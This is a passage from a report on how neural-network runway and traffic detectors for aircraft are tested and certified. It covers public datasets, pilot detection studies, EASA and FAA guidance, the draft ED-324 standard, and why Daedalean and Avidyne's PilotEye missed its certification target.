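*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) adds a mathematical model of the camera to the network. The verifier can then check properties of aircraft positions instead of pixels, and follow the aircraft's movement as the network steers it. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know. But the proof applies to the modelled runway, so engineers would still have to show that real runways look enough like it. For now, formal verification is more useful for finding weak spots and comparing networks than for proving that a landing system is safe.

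### Public tests of traffic detection

Traffic detection has fewer public tests. The largest source of real images is Amazon's Airborne Object Tracking data, released for a competition in 2021. It contains about 164 hours of flight and nearly 6 million greyscale images of 5 megapixels each. To rank the entries, Amazon allowed an average of at most one false alarm every two hours, which is one false track per 72,000 images at ten images a second.

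A team at Carnegie Mellon University used the data to develop AirTrack (2022), a system for small drones. It lines up successive images to cancel the camera's movement, which makes a distant aircraft easier to separate from the background. In the team's evaluation, the system tracked aircraft with a probability of more than 95% at distances up to 700 metres.

*AVOIDDS* (2023) combines a labelled set of aircraft images with a simulator, because detection rates alone do not show how many collisions a system would prevent. If a detector misses an aircraft at 3 kilometres but finds it at 2, the delay may not matter, but a miss in the last few seconds could be fatal. The simulator draws the view from one aircraft, runs the detector, passes any detection to a collision-avoidance program, moves both aircraft, and draws the next view. Researchers can repeat the same encounters with and without the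 system and compare how many end in a near-collision. They can also use labels for the weather and other conditions to see which ones make a detector perform worse.

ASTM's F3442 standard for small drones uses this kind of comparison. When the other aircraft has no transponder, the standard allows at most 30% of the near-collisions that would happen without the drone's system. This is far more lenient than the one miss in 100 in the earlier example of an advisory system on a light aeroplane. But the figures are for different aircraft, and a camera system could pass one test and fail the other because the 30% measures an improvement, while the one in 100 comes from a limit on accidents per flight hour.

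### How well pilots spot other aircraft

Pilots set a low standard for spotting other aircraft. In flight tests that MIT Lincoln Laboratory published in 1991, private pilots who had no warning of another aircraft saw it in 36 of 64 encounters, at a median distance of about one nautical mile. In earlier tests by the laboratory, pilots who knew where to look searched about eight times as effectively. This is good evidence that an advisory display can help even if the pilot still has to find the other aircraft by eye.

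Detection distance matters because pilots need time to react. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for recognising the danger, deciding what to do and turning the aircraft. Two light aircraft approaching head-on at 100 knots each take 18 seconds to close a gap of one nautical mile, but only 7 seconds to close one of 700 metres. At AirTrack's distance, a pilot would usually react too late, although a drone that reacts automatically needs less time and usually flies more slowly.

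AirTrack's 700 metres and the pilots' one nautical mile measure different things, so they do not show that pilots are better than cameras. AirTrack almost always tracks the other aircraft within 700 metres, while the pilots' figure excludes the 28 encounters in which they saw nothing. A fair comparison would put both in the same encounters and record the share of aircraft each detects at each distance.

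### Agreement and conflict with the developers' results

The public runway tests support Daedalean's finding that unfamiliar runways are harder. On the same scale and at the same image size, one of the detectors in Zouzou and colleagues' study scored 0.97 on new pictures of its training runways, while the detector in *YOLO-RWY* scored 0.76 on synthetic pictures of unfamiliar ones. The networks differ, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Chigot and colleagues' results also fit with Daedalean's decision to add simulated images to its photographs and with the prototype's trouble in the evening. But the prototype's camera recorded very little light, and training on simulated night images can't help a network detect a runway that the camera didn't capture.

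The evidence on traffic detection fits the developers' choices less well. Cima and colleagues had their network examine one image at a time because this simplifies the statistics and the safety analysis. AirTrack's designers combined successive images because distant aircraft are faint. Their system also differs in other ways, so its results do not show how much combining images matters. Daedalean could measure this by running both designs on Amazon's images with the same limit on false alarms.

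Because no error figures from Airbus are available for its A350 landings, the closest comparison is the 58.6 that Chigot and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, obtained using only real photographs. They used a standard research network and a small part of the data a manufacturer could collect, so the software that landed the A350 may have been much more accurate.

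## What regulators adopted and whether a system has been certified

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have certified a neural network for runway or traffic detection on a crewed aircraft. EASA has incorporated much of the two joint studies into its guidance and has proposed its first rules on AI, while the FAA still handles applications case by case. Daedalean and its partner Avidyne hoped to have their traffic detector certified in 2023, but neither seems to have announced a certification.

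### The legal standing of the studies

The joint reports do not bind EASA or the FAA. In the EU, aviation regulations are binding law. Below them, EASA publishes certification specifications and acceptable means of compliance, which describe how a company can show that its product complies. The two EASA–Daedalean studies do not belong to any of these categories. A company can reuse their arguments in an application, but EASA is free to reject them.

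The FAA report is no more binding. According to Avionics News' *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Avionics* (2023), it came out of a project with the research division of the FAA's William J. Hughes Technical Center, which does not issue certificates.

The studies have had most of their influence through EASA's concept papers, which set out the evidence the agency expects to ask for. EASA published the first, for Level 1 systems, in December 2021 and extended it to Level 2 in March 2024. EASA describes even the 2024 edition as not yet definitive and warns that following it does not guarantee approval, so Avionics News went too far when it wrote that the 2021 guidance requires companies to follow the W-shaped process.

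EASA can still give the guidance some force in a particular project. When an applicant proposes something the existing specifications do not cover, the agency opens a Certification Review Item, a document that records the problem and what the applicant must do about it. EASA says it may refer to the concept paper in that document, so ideas from the joint studies could shape the approval of a real product before general rules exist.

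### How the landing system measures up to EASA's objectives

The 2024 edition goes through Daedalean's landing system objective by objective, using evidence from the 2020 study and the FAA project. The table lists seven of the entries with EASA's reference codes.

| What the applicant should do | What EASA lists for the landing system |
|---|---|
| Write complete requirements for the system and its parts (DA-02, DA-04, DA-05) | Not done explicitly, though it would be "a central part of a real assessment" |
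| Check the labels on the images (DM-02-SL) | Manual review, statistical analysis and comparison with other data |
| Verify that the network copes with adverse conditions (LM-13) | Saliency maps, and an analysis of how the network's errors affect the calculated position |
| Verify the generalisation bound on the test set (LM-14) | The FAA study's results on different sets of images |
| Assess the differences between the training and flight computers (IMP-07) | A plan to do most checks on the flight computer, but the test flights did not use production hardware |
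| Tell the user when conditions are unsafe for the system (EXP-19) | The system disables its output when an image is unfamiliar or the uncertainty is high |
| Decide whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection (SRM-01) | No extra layer, because the other objectives "can be fully covered" |

Some of the best evidence is for the accuracy of the labels. Daedalean checked them using ISO 2859-1, a standard for factory inspection. An inspector checks a random sample from each batch and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains too many errors. This catches careless work with little effort, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the labelers and inspectors both make.

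The evidence on adverse conditions is much weaker because neither the saliency maps nor the error analysis measures how the network performs in haze or rain.

The generalisation bound relies on a million test images that Daedalean never collected. During the flights, Daedalean switched off its detector of unfamiliar images. EASA attributes the use of uncertified hardware to a lack of time.

Given these gaps, the decision that no extra protection is needed looks premature. The words "can be" make it a prediction about a finished product, and an applicant would have to close the gaps before reusing it. The planned system also has a monitor that disables the guidance. Many engineers would call this a layer of protection, but EASA counts it under other objectives.

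EASA used the example to find out whether its objectives were practical and did not intend it to be complete. The exercise worked reasonably well for that purpose, because most objectives have an identifiable kind of evidence, even where that evidence is limited. But the example is not an assessment of a product, and a company that copied it into an application would be missing the requirements against which EASA judges everything else.

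### EASA's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first draft rules on AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. That act leaves aircraft mainly to aviation law, so the maker of a runway detector would continue to deal with EASA. However, new aviation rules must take account of the act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality and human oversight.

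AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) explains that EASA's proposal is the first of two. It contains general requirements for systems that assist people or work with them. The second proposal will apply these requirements to each area of aviation, including aircraft certification. Ryan reports that the comment period on the first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September.

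EASA's plan covers rules on pilots, air traffic controllers, airports, ground equipment and drone traffic, along with all the related certification specifications, and this breadth helps explain the pace of the work. If EASA adopted only the first proposal, the maker of a runway detector would know roughly what evidence to collect but not how that evidence fitted into the certification rules for a particular aircraft.

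In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that a regulator might ask an applicant. For a runway detector, these would include how the developer selected and labelled the images, whether the tests covered abnormal conditions, and how anyone would notice the network's performance declining in service. The suggestion in the landing example for noticing a decline is to record the cases in which the system disagrees with GPS or ILS.

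The question about users would be harder for a traffic detector. EASA asks whether the human's expected role is realistic, and says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Cima and colleagues assumed that the display leaves pilots as alert as before, and an applicant who assumed the same would probably need experiments to support it. EASA's slides on the proposal also suggest this, because they move over-reliance on AI from the agency's ethics objectives to human factors, alongside training and display design.

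### Approving a network that will change

Certification also continues after the first approval, and the existing rules for this stage do not fit neural networks well. EASA lists several parts of its product certification rules that may need new guidance.

The type design is the set of drawings and specifications that define exactly what the authority approved. For a detector, it clearly has to include the weights. It is less clear whether the type design should include the training images and settings, which have no effect on the approved network in flight but would be needed to reproduce it.

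EASA classifies design changes as minor or major. A suitably approved company can usually handle minor changes itself, but EASA has to examine major ones. If a developer adds 1,000 pictures of wet runways to a set of 200,000 and retrains the network, the data grow by only half a percent, but every weight may change. Treating each retraining as major would give developers a reason to put off improvements, while treating it as minor could allow a network that had lost some of its old abilities to reach aircraft without EASA examining it.

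The rules on reporting defects are similarly hard to apply. A manufacturer must collect reports of failures and investigate whether they point to a design flaw. A traffic detector approved with a known miss rate will miss some aircraft even when it works as designed, so a single miss is weak evidence of a flaw. The manufacturer would need enough data from service to tell whether misses occurred more often than the approval allowed. Misses are hard to count unless the other aircraft has a transponder.

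Rules for autonomous use are further off. EASA's first proposal does not cover such use. The June 2026 draft concept paper, which EASA calls a "vector of exploration", does cover it and was open for comment until 12 August.

### The ED-324 standard

DO-178C became the usual route to certification for avionics software because industry wrote it and regulators accepted it. A joint group from two standards bodies, Europe's EUROCAE and America's SAE, is trying to produce the equivalent for machine learning. EUROCAE calls the document ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

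EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard from 1 August to mid-September 2025. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists ED-324 among the standards under development, and EUROCAE does not appear to have released a final version since. After publication, EASA and the FAA would each still have to recognise it as an acceptable way to comply, possibly with conditions.

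ED-324 is a process standard. It would set out what a developer should plan, check and record for a runway or traffic detector, much as DO-178C does for ordinary code. The acceptable error rate would still come from each aircraft's safety assessment, so the standard would not determine whether, for example, a median angle error of 1.7 degrees on unfamiliar runways is good enough.

Following the standard should at least produce the kind of evidence EASA wants. In EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025), members from EASA, Airbus and the engineering company KBR discuss how the standard's contents trace to EASA's concept paper. A developer that has organised its work around EASA's objectives would probably have to rearrange documents more than repeat tests.

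### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once approved, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It favours starting with lower-risk applications and relying on industry standards where possible. The runway and traffic detectors are learned AI, and a pilot's aid on a light aircraft is the kind of application the FAA wants to start with. But the roadmap is a plan for the agency's own work and sets no objectives for applicants.

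A company applying in the United States has to meet the existing safety requirements and agree with the FAA on anything those requirements don't cover. They do this through an issue paper, the FAA's counterpart to EASA's Certification Review Item. Both documents are normally confidential, which protects the applicant's designs but prevents other companies from learning from them and outsiders from seeing what standard the regulator set.

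The FAA has also published research on a runway alignment system at level A. This research may inform later policy, but like the Daedalean report, it does not currently entitle an applicant to approval.

The FAA and EASA are trying to align their methods. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that their leaders will regularly review progress on certification pathways and flight deck automation. A small manufacturer selling on both sides of the Atlantic could save more money from agreement on one set of tests than from any single rule. The announcement does not specify what either agency would accept from a neural network.

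### PilotEye's missed certification date

Among publicly known neural-network systems for runway or traffic detection, PilotEye has come closest to certification. It combines Daedalean's traffic detection with Avidyne's hardware. Avidyne's founder, Dan Schwinn, heard about Daedalean in 2016 and visited it in Zurich in 2018 (Hughes, 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*). The companies became partners in 2020, and Avidyne announced PilotEye at the Oshkosh air show in July 2021 (Avidyne, 2021).

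The next step was to apply for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. An undated roadmap on Daedalean's website lists such an application for traffic detection, apparently from late 2021 or early 2022. It then lists an FAA issue paper and an EASA Certification Review Item, and marks the company's position just after them. So both regulators had evidently begun working out how to assess the system, but neither step shows that they found it acceptable.

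The same roadmap sets a target of 2023 for the level C certificates and 2024 for the level B landing system, although EASA's initial limits on machine learning exclude level B. In May 2023, Hughes reported that Avidyne still aimed to get FAA certification for PilotEye that year, with EASA validating it at the same time. Three years after the target, there is no sign that either authority has approved it. A company would have good reason to advertise the first certified neural network of this kind, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that no certificate exists. It is unclear whether the application is still active.

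The drone maker Destinus has since bought Daedalean. Alcock reports in *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* that Destinus agreed on 5 August 2025 to pay about $225 million. Warwick writes in *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean* that Destinus started in 2021 with plans for hypersonic aircraft and later turned to uncrewed aircraft for military and civil customers. Its Ruta cruise missile is in use in Ukraine.

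The sale closed in December 2025. According to the announcement carried by ASDNews (2025), Daedalean will continue its civil work, including pilot assistance, while the merger speeds up military uses such as navigation without satellite signals and guidance for interceptors. The announcement gives no date for certifying PilotEye.

### Approvals that other systems have received

Regulators have approved several related systems, but none of those approvals shows that any regulator accepts a neural network as a runway or traffic detector on a crewed aircraft.

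Camera-based landing aids without neural networks have been in service for years. Gulfstream won FAA certification in 2001 for an infrared camera that shows the pilot the view ahead on a transparent screen. The pilot, not the software, recognises the runway, so the manufacturer has to show that the image is clear, prompt and correctly aligned, which conventional tests can establish.

Automatic landing is also available on small aircraft. If the pilot cannot fly, Garmin's Emergency Autoland, first certified in 2020, takes over, chooses an airport and lands. It finds the runway by satellite navigation and a database, and uses a radar altimeter near the ground. Daleo (2026) reports in *Embraer’s Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Obtains Triple Certification* that Embraer calls its new Phenom 300EV the largest business jet certified with the system. Regulators will evidently approve a system that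 lands a small aircraft without a pilot's help, at least when its sensors and software fit existing certification methods.

The prototypes needed a much weaker kind of permission. Avionics News describes Daedalean's test aircraft in Florida as an experimental Cessna 182. An experimental certificate lets a company fly a design that has not been shown to meet the rules, within limits that protect the public. The certificate does not indicate whether the equipment would meet those rules.

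Drone operators often work under waivers. In 2019 the FAA allowed a team in Kansas to inspect power lines with a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight. A camera system from Iris Automation watched for other aircraft in place of human observers. The FAA approved that operation for a particular route and conditions, after considering how little traffic there was and how little harm a small drone could do. The same system on a passenger aeroplane would need a separate approval, based on far more evidence.

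In August 2026, New Zealand's aviation authority certified Merlin, which develops autonomous flight systems, as a design organisation. The certificate lets the company approve some designs internally, according to AirPro News' *Merlin Inc Earns New Zealand Part 146 Design Organization Certificate* (2026). It reflects the regulator's confidence in Merlin's staff and procedures, but it does not certify a detector.

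### Why certification has taken so long

Neither Avidyne nor Daedalean appears to have explained the delay publicly, so any account of it rests on indirect evidence.

Unfinished rules help explain why the project was slow, but they are a weaker explanation for why the companies missed their 2023 target. ED-324 is still a draft, EASA has yet to adopt its proposal, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* finds that EASA's framework offers limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its network. An applicant can lose months negotiating each of these points. But regulators certify novel equipment before general rules exist, usually through issue papers and review items, and Daedalean expected to get its first certificate this way. The companies also knew how incomplete the rules were when they set the target.

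Hardware probably contributed to the delay, although no published schedule shows that the PilotEye computer was late. When Daedalean replaced the landing prototype's graphics processor with a chip it thought it could certify, it had to redesign the computer, convert the networks to run on it and measure their errors again. Airbus says its landing system also requires a full understanding of the hardware, so the problem is not limited to one small company.

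The detector's performance is harder to judge because Daedalean has published no miss rate for it. The size of its data collection gives some idea of what the company could have demonstrated. According to Avionics News, by early 2023 it had 1.2 million images from 500 hours of video, including 7,000 encounters with another aircraft. Each encounter lasted 10 to 20 seconds and, at six images per second, produced 60 to 120 images. Images from the same encounter are not independent, like frames from one landing approach, so the number of encounters matters more than the number of images.

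Daedalean needed most of its 7,000 encounters for training. If it had kept them all for testing and the system had missed none, it could have claimed with 99.9% confidence a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000. Testing on a tenth of them without a miss would support, at the same confidence, a rate below about 1 in 100. In the earlier example, which assumed one collision threat per 1,000 flight hours, that rate was just low enough for an advisory system on the lightest aeroplanes but a hundred times too high for commuter aircraft.

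Even the lower figure depends on the encounters resembling real ones. Daedalean staged many of them with rented aeroplanes and helicopters and its partners' aircraft. Collecting enough encounters with gliders, balloons and other non-cooperative traffic, in enough kinds of weather, would take a small company years. A shortage of test evidence is therefore a plausible cause of the delay, whatever the detector's true miss rate.

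Market size and competition may matter more for what happens next. Certification costs about the same whether a company sells a hundred units or ten thousand. If it cost $20 million and 2,000 owners bought the system, each would have to pay $10,000 towards certification, on top of the price of the equipment. Many owners of light aircraft can buy a receiver that shows transponder-equipped traffic for far less. An emergency landing function would also have to compete with Garmin's, which is already certified.

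Armed forces approve their own aircraft and do not need a civil certificate for a drone. The sale to Destinus came two years after the missed date, so it can't have caused the delay. But Daedalean's new owner can earn money from camera navigation without waiting for EASA or the FAA, and it now has to divide the same engineers between that work and PilotEye.
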